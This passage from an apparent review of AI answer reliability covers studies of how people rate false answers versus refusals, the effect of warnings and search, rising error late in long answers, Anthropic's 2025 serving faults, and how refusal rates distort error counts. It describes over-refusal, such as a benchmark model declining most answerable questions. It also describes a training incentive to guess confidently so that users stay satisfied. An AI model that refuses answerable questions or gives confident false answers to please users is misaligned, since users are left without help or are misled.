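People can still prefer a false answer to an honest refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people true answers, false answers and refusals, using text from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a five-point scale, people rated false answers 0.82 points less accurate than true ones. Working back from the overall average gives false answers a score of about 3.1, slightly above the midpoint. But people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.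 A bare refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no clear difference when they were frequent.

When a model refused some questions, people didn't trust its remaining answers more, either. A developer who trains a model on user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to make it guess, in addition to the incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

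### Warnings, search tools and expertise

General warnings reduce trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, 384 people received structured information about the risks of language models and 116 did not. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the information and 3.13 without it, a moderate effect (d = −0.45). But lower trust doesn't necessarily improve judgment, because a reader who trusts every answer a little less will also reject more true ones.

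Search gives readers something to compare an answer with. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either a search engine or a model's explanations. Both groups were about equally accurate overall. Those who read explanations worked faster, but they relied too much on the model when it was wrong. Explanations that argued both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not clearly beat search. Giving people both explanations and search results was no better than giving them search results alone.

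Specialists should do better in their own field, but these experiments tested students, crowdworkers and general professionals. The physicians in the study by He and colleagues were looking for faults, but a doctor reading a summary between two patients is more like the raters who had three minutes.

### The decline within a long answer

Readers who check an answer may start at the top and stop once the first few claims turn out to be true. This is risky because, as Chakrabarti found in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, the later claims in a long answer are more often false. A program based on Claude searched the web for support for each claim made by 11 open models with up to 32 billion weights. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of prompts on 401 topics. The final column is the product of the two before it and is approximate, since those two seem to come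 from different statistical fits.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because the relative rise generally grows with size. However, the last column shows that the largest model makes the fewest unsupported claims even at the end. In percentage points, the rise is largest in the 4B model (about 23) and smaller in the 32B model (17).

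The relative measure is also biased against models that start well. On biographies, the relative rise in the rate of unsupported claims was 5.8% for the 1.7B model and 229.6% for the 32B model, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of a 39-fold increase. But 90% of the smaller model's claims were already unsupported at the start, so its rate couldn't have risen by more than 11%. Larger models also didn't always decline more by this measure. On questions about topics that real users had raised with chatbots, the 14B model declined less than the 8B model.

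Some decline would occur even if no error led to another, because a biography usually opens with well-known facts and gets to obscure ones later. Chakrabarti's intervention suggests that this ordering isn't the whole explanation. When a stronger model helped choose tokens after the first false claim, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. The weaker model's uncertainty returned to normal within about one token of the error, which helps explain why semantic entropy misses many of the later errors.

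A long answer of this kind resembles the confidently wrong phase on a small scale, because the facts get worse while the prose stays fluent. But the cause is different, since the model's weights don't change while it writes and its next answer starts afresh. Readers have reason to check claims near the end of a long answer as well as those at the beginning.

### The Claude faults of 2025

A documented decline in Anthropic's Claude began in August 2025, when users complained that its answers had become worse. One developer, in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), described "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in the company's programming tool. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance.

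Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models, and said the company never lowers quality because of demand. The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. In its worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second put odd characters or broken code into some outputs. The third was in the step that finds the most probable next tokens and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows language models closely, quoted a company notice that dated one of the faults in Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4.

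Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline that users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final result can miss them. Its privacy rules also made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations behind the complaints. The fault in token selection was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an engineer who retried a bad example might have seen a good answer.

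Only the second fault clearly produced visibly broken text. The other two could have produced well-formed false answers, but the public accounts don't report factual accuracy, so how often they did is unknown. Many of the complaints came from programming, where code that doesn't run gives immediate feedback. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed such feedback to stop trusting a bad advisor. Someone asking about history during the same weeks would have been much less likely to notice errors.

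The incident doesn't fit the confidently wrong phase well. The faults affected how servers ran the models, not what the models had learned, and quality returned once engineers fixed the faults. The incident does show that a large company's tests can miss a decline for weeks while its customers notice it.

### Error rates and abstentions

A model's rate of false answers depends heavily on how often it declines to answer, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is degrading. Nahar and colleagues cite a benchmark, HalluLens, in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered. That model dates from 2024, so the figure isn't a guide to the models of late 2026, but it shows why a comparison has to report errors and refusals together.

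A model's measured error rate can also depend on how the test questions are written. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that many benchmark questions leave out information needed to answer them, and that rewriting these questions raises accuracy.

The invented figures below show two models that give the same number of false answers in June.

| Of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
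|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, January | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Model A, June | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Model B, January | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Model B, June | 60 | 35 | 5 |

Model A's false answers more than tripled because it stopped declining to answer, and it now gets more questions right. Model B has become less accurate. A test in June alone would find 35 false answers from each, so it couldn't show which model had become less accurate. Model B is in the confidently wrong phase only if its fluency, format and confidence have not fallen since January. None of the studies and incident reports described here tracked accuracy, fluency, format and confidence together in a deployed model, so they don't show that any deployed model has gone through the phase.
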